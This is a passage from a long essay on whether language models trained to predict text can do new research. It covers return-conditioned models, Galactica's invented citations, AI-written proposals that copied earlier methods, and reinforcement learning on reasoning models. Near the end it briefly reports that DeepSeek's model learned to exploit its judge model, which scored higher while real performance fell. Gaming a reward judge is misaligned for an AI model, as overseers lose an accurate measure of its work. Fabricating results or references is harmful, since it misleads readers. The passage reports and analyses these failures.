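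This limit is not absolute. In a small test, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, then had it find short routes. Its routes were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8% of them joined pieces of different walks into a path that was not in the data. The model predicted which returns were achievable, and the program favoured the higher ones, so the user didn't have to choose a target return. Language models can also join separate pieces of knowledge, as in the tests with fictional companies and founders.

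### Good results that came from luck

Suppose a player can take a sure 3 points or a gamble that gives 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 1 point. The data contains 1,000 attempts, half of them gambles, and about 50 of the gambles won.

If a user asks for 10, the model always gambles, because every attempt in its data that returned 10 was a gamble. It then earns 1 point on average. If the user asks for 3, the model takes the sure option and earns 3. Asking for the higher score therefore leads to a worse result, and training on a million attempts instead of a thousand would not change the model's choice.

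Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied a similar problem with one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles that lose on average. The recorded players chose each action a third of the time. One gamble loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1, and it accounts for a third of the attempts that returned 1. A model asked for 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time, and its expected result is (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) ≈ −0.17. In the experiment, Decision Transformer scored −0.02 out of a possible 1. It did better at Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random (0.80) and at the number puzzle 2048 (0.57).

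They also prove that a model trained this way, with unlimited data, reliably reaches a requested goal only if knowing that an attempt will reach the goal doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next. If we know a gambler will end with 10 points, we know the gamble will pay out, so a return of 10 fails this condition. In a game without chance, any goal in the data meets the condition, because repeating the same moves brings the same result.

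Their remedy is to change the labels. A network sorts the attempts into groups so that an attempt's group reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Each attempt then gets its group's average return as its label. In the example above, every gamble would be labelled 1, whether it won or lost, and every sure choice 3, so asking for the highest label would select the sure option. With these labels, the scores rose to 1.0 on the gambling problem, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that a model conditioned on average returns can still blend two very different behaviours that have the same average.

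### Between the examples and beyond them

When no trajectory in the data reached the requested return, the formula for a perfect predictor gives zero for every action, so it can't be used to choose between them. The model's answer then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, trained a model on a large collection of recorded walks by a simulated four-legged robot. The model received a target position instead of a return and had to walk the robot there. When they deleted walks throughout the area, leaving 50%, 30% or 10%, the robot still reached the requested points with reasonable accuracy. When they deleted every walk to certain regions, it did noticeably worse in those regions. The test doesn't directly measure skill, because a position isn't a level of quality, but a request for better work than any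 in the data also asks for something in a region the data doesn't cover.

*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the range problem in a task with a single state, where the player chooses a number *a* and earns 1 − *a*². The best choice is 0, but the training data contained only numbers more than 0.5 away from it, so every recorded choice earned less than 0.75. Decision Transformer had little ability to go beyond these choices. Letting another model set the target, which helps with joining attempts, did not solve the problem.

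Methods with a critic, a separate network that estimates how much an action will earn, did find the better numbers. Lin and colleagues' method starts with the action Decision Transformer suggests, adjusts it in small steps to raise the critic's estimate, and uses the action with the highest estimate. This works well when the reward is smooth, because a critic trained on data from both sides of the gap can estimate that the peak lies between them. Lin and colleagues think most practical tasks have smooth rewards. That seems doubtful for research, where a small change to a proof can make it worthless.

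Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a target far above the training data as a request to extrapolate, with nothing in training to constrain the model's response. In Rawat's simulation of a shop pricing perishable stock, Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible income and plain imitation earned 96.8%, so asking for a high return brought no gain when the recorded prices were already good. When nine-tenths of the recorded pricing was random, imitation still earned at least 95%, but Decision Transformer fell to 86%. Rawat explains that imitation could still recover the most common price in each situation, much as a low temperature removed scattered blunders in chess. Asking for a high return made the model depend on a small number of unusual records.

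### Quality labels in language-model training

Developers can label text much as they label games. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on controllable text mostly gave each text one fixed class, whereas Decision Transformer's label, the return still to come, changes as an attempt proceeds.

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues applied fixed labels to pre-training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Automatic scorers rated passages of the training text, and a marker before each passage labeled it good or bad. After training, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker. They tested this on offensive language, personal information and Python code style. The method reduced unwanted output up to tenfold compared with ordinary pre-training, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pre-training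 followed by corrective training.

This is good evidence that a text model can learn what a quality label means and act on it, and the later experiments with web addresses also support this. But in both cases the data contained plenty of the kind of text the user requested. Korbak and colleagues' "good" marker also meant mainly that the text lacked faults a program could recognise, and no program can recognise an important new idea in the same way.

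A more detailed scale would not remove the limit. If developers rated every research paper from 1 to 10, a user could ask for a 10 and the model would predict a paper like the best existing ones. But the training data would contain no examples of an 11, just as it contained no examples of 2 points in the three-state problem. The developers would need to add papers that deserved an 11, or have the model make many new attempts and train it directly on the rewards.

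### Luck and the celebrated paper

Fame is a poor label for the same reason that a return of 10 was a poor label for the gamble. A paper may become famous because its methods were good, because a risky guess happened to be right, or because chance produced a striking result. Suppose 1,000 teams each test a surprising hypothesis, and 50 of the hypotheses are true. If the tests confirm 80% of the true ones and, by chance, 5% of the false ones, 40 teams report a real discovery and about 48 report a false one. If journals celebrate all these reports equally, more than half of the celebrated papers are wrong. A model given the label "celebrated" will predict a surprising hypothesis and a positive result, because all 88 papers have both.

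In a game, the model chooses the gamble and the game's rules determine whether it wins, but a text predictor writing a paper also writes the result. Given the heading of a prize-winning drug trial, it will probably write that the drug worked, even though no patient has taken it, because few people win prizes for drugs that didn't work. Paster and colleagues describe the same distortion in game records selected for high returns, where "the agent always wins the money when gambling". Knowing that a trial won a prize changes the odds that the drug worked, so asking for a prize-winning trial doesn't meet their condition for a goal that a model can reliably reach.

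Their remedy suggests a better label for empirical research. Developers could label each paper with the share of studies of similar design and sample size whose results other teams later reproduced. Asking for a high share would favour sound methods over lucky outcomes. Developers could do this only in fields where enough teams have repeated each other's work, and the model would still have to leave the results blank for someone to fill in.

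Luck matters much less in mathematics, because a correct proof stays correct however its author found it. It therefore makes sense to prompt a model with a label showing that a proof checker accepted the proof. Doing so would make valid proofs more likely, but the training examples with that label still wouldn't include a proof that nobody has found.

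## Galactica and papers that only look like research

Few fields have anything like a proof checker, so a model trained on the scientific literature learns how papers usually read, whether or not they are right. Meta released Galactica, the best-known model of this kind, in November 2022 and withdrew its public demo within three days. Galactica was close to a pure text predictor and was trained almost entirely on scientific text, so it shows what such a model produces when asked for research.

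### What Meta built

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) aimed to replace the search engine as the main way into the scientific literature. A search engine finds documents, but readers still have to combine what they contain. The team thought a language model could do this for them by writing literature reviews, encyclopaedia articles and lecture notes, and might also find connections between papers that nobody had noticed.

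Galactica's training text contained 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers and similar documents. The rest was mostly code, reference works and databases, and only 1% came from general web pages. The researchers marked the start and end of every reference, so a user could write a sentence, type the start marker and have the model fill in a paper to cite. The largest version had 120 billion parameters.

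Galactica beat several larger general-purpose models on scientific tests. For example, it wrote out 68.2% of a set of equations correctly, against 49.0% for a version of GPT-3. Given a machine-learning concept, it named the paper that introduced the concept 51.9% of the time. It scored 69.1% on concepts from other fields, but only 36.6% when it had to fill in references in the middle of real papers. No search program the researchers tried scored above 30.9% on any of these three citation tests. Unlike a search program, though, Galactica could name papers that don't exist.

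### Three days in public

Galactica came out on 15 November, according to Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*. Scientists soon posted examples of its fluent articles with false claims. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that some references credited real authors with papers that don't exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that "grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science" and found that the answers he got were all wrong or biased but sounded authoritative.

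In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, published in The Conversation, two researchers describe asking Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields. The model used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They objected that if only an expert can spot the errors, the explanations are useless to the people who need them.

These failures probably didn't come from the model continuing its prompts as fiction, because its training text contained so few stories. It wrote scientific articles, as users asked, but the articles were imitations. The form of the prompts made this more likely. Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that many people had maliciously prompted the model with article headings. Encyclopaedias hardly ever print an article saying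 that its subject doesn't exist, so the most likely continuation of a heading on an invented subject is a serious article about it.

Meta said it had "paused the demo for now" and left the models available to researchers. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He approvingly linked to a post that blamed the critic Gary Marcus for the withdrawal. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) responded that Meta, not Marcus, had made the decision.

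Meta's later replies were more measured. A year later, Joelle Pineau, its vice president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023) that Galactica was a research project that people had mistaken for a product, and that Meta took down the demonstration so that nobody would be misled into using it. She said that it made things up less often than other models did, but the article gives no figures. Willison (2023) quotes Taylor as saying that his team of eight was overstretched and had released a base model without checks, relying on four disclaimers about false output. Taylor told Lambert that the criticism was overblown, and hinted at other reasons for the withdrawal that he might not be free to discuss.

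Taylor also explained the invented references. His team had raised the demonstration's temperature to 0.7 because the prose read better, but this made the citations less accurate. Some of the failure therefore came from the demonstration's settings, and the model could cite more accurately than users saw. But even in the team's own tests, the largest model missed the right paper between 31% and 63% of the time.

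### Why the prose comes before the finding

Most of a paper's wording follows from its genre. Someone who has read a thousand drug trial reports can predict the order of the sections, the phrases that introduce the statistics and the closing call for further research, without knowing whether the drug works.

An example with some invented numbers shows how this affects training. Suppose a paper has 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's figure for an average one, and 50 of them state the new finding. A model with a fair command of scientific prose might have a penalty of 2 on each ordinary token and 6 on each of the 50, for a total of 5,550 × 2 + 50 × 6 = 11,400. If the model gets slightly better at the prose and its penalty on ordinary tokens falls to 1.9, the total falls by 555. That is more than the 300 it would fall by if the model learned to predict the finding with certainty.

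A model that has learned nearly everything about the prose can still gain the 300, but only by learning the science. Until it does, the 1% of tokens that matter in its papers may be wrong even if the rest are right. The newest science is also the hardest to learn from text. Taylor told Lambert that a creative model would need to be confident about the frontier of knowledge, where there is the least text to train on.

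References go wrong in a similar way. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that stores facts in its parameters may blend them. Suppose Smith wrote "Deep Models for Rainfall" and "Sparse Models for Traffic". A model that has learned both titles imprecisely might give "Traffic" a 40% chance after "Smith, Deep Models for", so four in ten references that begin this way would name a paper that doesn't exist. Every word in such a reference is plausible. A low temperature would avoid the error by making the model always pick "Rainfall".

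### A results table without an experiment

Training on more text can correct a blended reference, but it can't provide a measurement that nobody has made. Suppose a user gives a perfect predictor a paper about a new image classifier, up to the words "our method achieves an accuracy of". The best earlier method scores 84%. The predictor's training data leads it to the expectations below, which are invented for this example.

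| Accuracy | Chance that the experiment gives this result | Chance that researchers publish such a result | Share of published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| 84% | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| 85% | 20% | 80% | 48% |
| 86% | 10% | 90% | 27% |

The predictor follows the last column, because its task is to continue a paper. It writes 85% in about half of its drafts, and in all of them at a low temperature. But the most likely result of the experiment is 83%, which would be worse than the earlier method.

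The number is a forecast, but the paper presents it as an observation. The model writes "85%" in 48% of drafts whether the classifier really reaches 85% or only 83%, because the prompt is the same and the model never runs the classifier. Unlike a measurement, the number therefore can't be used to determine which accuracy is the true one. It can still be useful as a prediction made before any experiment, since models have picked out the real results of studies more often than chance.

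Other details make the forecast look more like a measurement. The model may add "± 0.2 over five runs" because papers in the field usually do, although its own predictions range from 83% to 86%. Repeated drafts at a low temperature will agree with one another, as repeated experiments do when a result is reliable.

A system that can run code can avoid this by copying the number from a real run, but the method it tests may still be somebody else's.

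### Borrowed methods

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 language technology experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do. Ten of those came from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

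The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every step of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores in response. In the end, 14% of the documents scored 5 and 10% scored 4, so 24% had copied or borrowed heavily. Including the claims they couldn't verify, the share was 36%. The experts gave only two documents a 1.

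"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the copied proposals, followed a 2023 paper on measuring language models' confidence step by step but renamed that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match. Experts in an earlier study by Si and colleagues had missed it. They were judging novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source, and on average they rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

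Software also did poorly at detecting copied work. The system that generated the proposals searches for similar papers and discards any proposal that is too close to one, but this removed only about 1% of them. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Models that received the original alongside the copy recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the original first, they caught 51% to 69%. The commercial checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 it checked.

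The study has weaknesses, some of which Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge. They told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have raised the scores. In four cases, researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered a score by two points or more, though such researchers may like to see their influence recognised. The experts saw no human-written proposals, so the study doesn't show whether graduate students would borrow less. With only 50 documents, the true rate could easily be 14% or 37%. The individual matches are still hard to dismiss, because Gupta and Pruthi published them for anyone to check.

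Five of the 14 showcase documents (36%) had verified scores of 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 36 new ones (19%). Both samples are small, and different experts judged each group. But people who choose examples for their resemblance to good research may well choose disguised copies of it.

### Invented references in published papers

References to non-existent works, like those Galactica produced, have since spread into the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. It found that such references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and it conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025. That is one for every 755 references in the whole audit, and the rate for 2025 alone must be higher because the audit also covers earlier years.

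The false references were spread across many papers, with few in each. They were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI help, and among small teams and early-career researchers. They also tended to credit already prominent scholars. Taylor and colleagues had seen a similar bias towards popular papers in Galactica's smaller versions.

Reviewers don't reliably catch fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 of them from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and examines why they got past peer review. A paper with a false reference may still report a real experiment, since a researcher may have used a chatbot only to fill in the bibliography. These studies count false references, which anyone can check by looking for the cited work. Invented measurements are harder to check, so their number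 is much harder to estimate.

### Do form and substance improve together?

The opposing view is that models move past imitation as they improve, because a better predictor has to get the content right as well. Some of the evidence comes from Galactica itself. Taylor and colleagues trained five sizes of the model and tested how well each could convert the formulas of 17,052 chemical compounds into their systematic names. The rules for these names are complicated, so a name can be well formed and still belong to a different compound.

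| Parameters | Valid names | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 88.0% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 87.7% | 10.7% |
| 30 billion | 90.3% | 15.4% |
| 120 billion | 90.8% | 39.2% |

Form improved before accuracy, as the arithmetic about prose would suggest. The model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote valid names nearly as often as the largest one, but almost all of them were wrong. Accuracy kept rising well past the size at which form stopped improving. Citation accuracy also rose steadily with size, from about 7% in the smallest model to between 37% and 69% in the largest.

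The model can work out the answers to these tasks from the prompt or remember them from its training. Larger models improved much less on proteins unlike those in the training data. Taylor and colleagues measured perplexity, which would be about 20 for a model that guessed at random among the 20 common amino acids. On a random sample of proteins, many with close relatives in the training data, perplexity fell from 15.8 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 5.5 for the 120-billion-parameter model. On 51 proteins whose nearest relatives they had removed from the training data, it fell only from 17.6 to 17.3. They suspected that half a million training proteins were too few and too similar, and that more varied data might help.

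Evidence from newer models supports both sides. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the models' proposals improved faster in detail and novelty than in how well they matched what had worked. But experts and proof checkers have accepted some results from recent AI systems, most of which were trained further after learning to predict text.

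## Reasoning models: what reinforcement learning drew out of base models

Most of that further training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers have the model write many solutions, check the final answers, and make the solutions with correct answers more likely, instead of looking for a prompt that leads the model to write a correct solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this method the key driver of recent progress on complex mathematical and programming tasks. They name OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as one of its first large-scale uses.

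Because this training can start from a plain text predictor, it gives evidence about the abilities such a model already has. If RL elicited an ability that was latent in the base model, a better prompt might have brought out some of it too. But if RL taught the model something new, its success is little evidence of what a prompt could have achieved.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually clean case. DeepSeek started with its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To make a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual training on worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. People also tend to leave out of their written solutions the points where they checked or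 corrected their work.

The prompt described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it through before answering. It did not say the assistant was brilliant. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

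The training algorithm, GRPO, compares a model's attempts at the same question. At each step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and each attempt received a score:

score = (reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

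The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. An outside summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, but the gain is very large either way. DeepSeek-V3, a version of the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2%.

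Memorised answers probably don't explain this. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad that took place after its base model's data ended. DeepSeek had removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, though it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer and contained more self-correction. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed for itself, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found similar self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL.

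R1-Zero received no worked examples during RL, but its base model had been pre-trained on many. DeepSeek notes that the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and RL then identified and strengthened the good ones. DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

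### One try and 256 tries

Yue and colleagues tested this idea by giving base models more tries. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct, a measure called pass@*k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
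| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| One in a billion | 1 in 62 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 in a million |

A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries looks unable to solve it on an ordinary test, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance per attempt were one in a billion, it would have had only about a 0.5% chance of a single success even if DeepSeek had used all 5.3 million attempts on that problem.

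The study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. It made similar comparisons for code and for questions about images, though the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training. Both versions of each model got the same plain prompt, without examples. The RL-trained versions were much better on the first try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and often passed them. On one set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 tries.

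Yue and colleagues also did their own training on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the results on 821 competition problems they had kept out of training.

| Model | Right on one try | Solved in at least one of 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

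As training continued, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but stopped solving some that it had solved only occasionally. On the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL version failed four that the starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not.

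Yue and colleagues conclude that RL draws on solutions already present in the base model, which they treat as an upper bound. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, that the RL-trained models solved about as many problems as the base model rather than fewer. With six RL algorithms, the share of the held-out problems solved within 256 tries ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six finished just above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six beat the base model by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

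A program that picked AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level word problems and for five of six AIME problems, not counting an ambiguous one. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because code has to pass every test.

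They also measured how probable the RL model's solutions were under the base model, and found them to be the kind of text it readily produces. This evidence is weaker because it covers two problems and the measure averages over all the tokens in a solution. If a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive step that the base model would take once in a million tries, that step raises the average penalty per token by only about 0.014. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes RL's contribution to a small number of decisions like this, which the base model would not make.

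Training on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The trained version did better than the base model however many tries each was given. This resembles the result with recorded games, where a model could reach higher scores after training on better attempts.

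*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, reports a similar comparison on 30 problems. With 64 tries each, the base model solved 20 and the RL version 19, and the RL version solved none of the 10 that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but calls it decisive only for its own training setup.

### Better sampling without training

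If RL mostly makes a base model's better solutions more common, a different way of sampling might do the same without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this with power sampling, which sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions rather than those of each next token, as a low temperature does.

In an invented example, a model has a 40% chance of opening with method A, which always leads to the same solution. It has a 60% chance of opening with method B, which leads to one of three other solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. Sharpening each step by raising its probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives A only 16%. Sharpening whole solutions in the same way gives A's solution 84%, because it is the most probable complete text. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole solutions helps reasoning because some openings look attractive but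 lead to no good continuation.

A computer can't list every possible solution, so the method approximates:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. A program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions. It usually keeps the more probable one, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each.
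4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats.

It uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary writing. It needs no answer key, because it relies only on the model's own probabilities. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per question.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | PhD-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
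| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to RL in mathematics and science and did better in programming, which the RL had not covered. Its answers were also more varied, so it solved more problems than the RL version when each had several tries. But sampling at an ordinary low temperature accounts for about 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained in mathematics. Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing scattered errors, which is also what let ChessFormer beat the players it learned from.

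Karan and Du's most dramatic result, on a small Microsoft model called Phi-3.5-mini, needs more caution. Power sampling solved 73.2% of the programming problems, against 13.4% for the RL version. But the RL version was a weak baseline, because it did worse than the model before RL (21.3%) and had barely improved in mathematics. Phi-3.5-mini had also already been post-trained.

Later, *Power-SMC* (2026) made power sampling 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. But on harder AIME problems, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found that power sampling gave Qwen3-4B-Base little or no benefit. Power sampling got 13.8% of the 2025 problems right, compared with 13.3% for always choosing the most probable token. On problems from the three earlier years, power sampling got 10.0% right, compared with 11.1%. It also raised the share of responses that ended without an answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

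The method depends on correct solutions being among the most probable ones, so, like a low temperature, it would probably suppress an unusual idea.

### Problems that hundreds of tries don't solve

The developers of the RL models that Yue and colleagues tested had already rejected the idea that RL only reorders what a base model would write. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes the improvement as "a genuine enhancement". ProRL, a separate line of work, claims that RL can expand what a model can solve if training runs longer, covers more varied tasks, and periodically resets the reference model that limits how far training can drift. *What Broke & Why* mentions these claims but does not test them.

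*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked at problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. During RL, a noticeable fraction became solvable, both among mathematics problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. As training went on, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems, which offset the gain. This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no growth in the total number of solvable problems.

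A base model can fail a problem 256 times and still have some chance of solving it. If its chance is 0.1% per try, it will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time, and it will solve the problem at least once in another 256 tries 23% of the time. Some of the newly solved problems might therefore have been solved without reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison would be with a second set of tries by the base model.

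GRPO's scores suggest why RL should struggle with the hardest problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt fails, there is no successful solution to reinforce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm of this family can progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. A language model gives almost every text some probability above zero, so the proof taken literally rules out very little, but in practice a chance of one in a billion has the same effect as zero.

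*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a way to forecast this. In its small artificial world, whether RL taught a model a new action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with that action, which developers can estimate before training. With 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, successes should appear in about 16 groups if the action succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and in none if it succeeds once in a billion. The study also took a first look at a real 7-billion-parameter model, but that model couldn't play whole games reliably enough for RL.

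Partial credit can help where successes are rare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce a result that it initially reached about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only complete success was rewarded, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. In a second experiment, growing rewards for each correct step took a model above 90%. But rewarding correct steps requires knowing what they are, and a researcher working on an open problem doesn't.

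### Long solutions from familiar steps

Training a model with RL on easier problems can also make a nearly impossible one solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 56 million tries, so 256 tries will almost certainly all fail. On a three-step problem it succeeds 34% of the time, so nearly every group of 16 attempts contains a success and RL can improve each step. If this training raises the model's accuracy to 95% per step, it solves the 50-step problem 7.7% of the time, and 256 tries will almost always include a success.

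The arithmetic holds only if the model knows which steps to take, and researchers disagree about whether RL can teach that. In a study by Yuan and colleagues, summarised in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the base model had the separate skills but had seen no examples that combined them. RL taught it combinations that carried over to new tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result for chains of algebra problems. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when earlier training had included some two-part chains, but it brought no improvement without them, even though the model could do each part separately.

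Other experiments find that combining skills is possible but uneven:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model handled more numbers than in training and arrangements of the arithmetic that it had not practised, though some deeply nested arrangements remained difficult.
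- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills did not reliably improve the combined tasks. Its examples include writing proofs, where the difficulty is choosing lemmas and putting them in order.
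- *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on isolated mathematical skills and limited gains when problems combined them. Where a problem needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

The difference between the last two kinds of problem in *OMEGA* matters most for research. Many useful results combine known methods, and RL may help with those. Results that need a new method resemble the problems on which RL hardly changed accuracy.

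*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how far RL's gains spread. On 60 hard problems the model met repeatedly in training, its solve rate rose from 10% to 28%. The rate did not change on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set, though the method could have missed problems the model already solved occasionally. Showing the model a stronger model's derivation raised success on the same 60 problems from 12% to 59%, but again did not help on similar ones. The habit of finishing an answer did carry over, since every problem requires it, so part of the improvement after RL may come from models completing answers they would previously have left unfinished.

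*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent RL runs from the same base model tended to improve the same problems, while runs from different base models improved different ones. If RL found new methods by luck, separate runs would probably improve more varied problems. The result suggests that the base model largely determines what RL can achieve, whether the base model supplies complete solutions or only the parts.

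### Someone has to recognise the right answer

Every comparison over many tries relies on an answer key. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its tries, 256 tries contain about 5 right answers and 251 wrong ones, with nothing to show which are right. Yue and colleagues use the measure to test what a model can do, and note that practical methods for choosing an answer may miss the correct one. A majority vote, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score, would fail in this example if any single wrong answer appeared more than about five times.

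An imperfect checker can pass more wrong answers than right ones. If it accepted every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it would pass about 5 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so fewer than a third of the accepted answers would be right.

Even in mathematics, DeepSeek's rewards covered only questions with a final answer to compare. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training set because their correctness is difficult to determine. Proof checkers need a formal language, and most mathematics is written in ordinary prose. For general requests, DeepSeek used a second model to judge the answers, and the main model learned to exploit it. The judge's scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek lists hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power as the keys to its method, and calls tasks without a reliable checker an open challenge.

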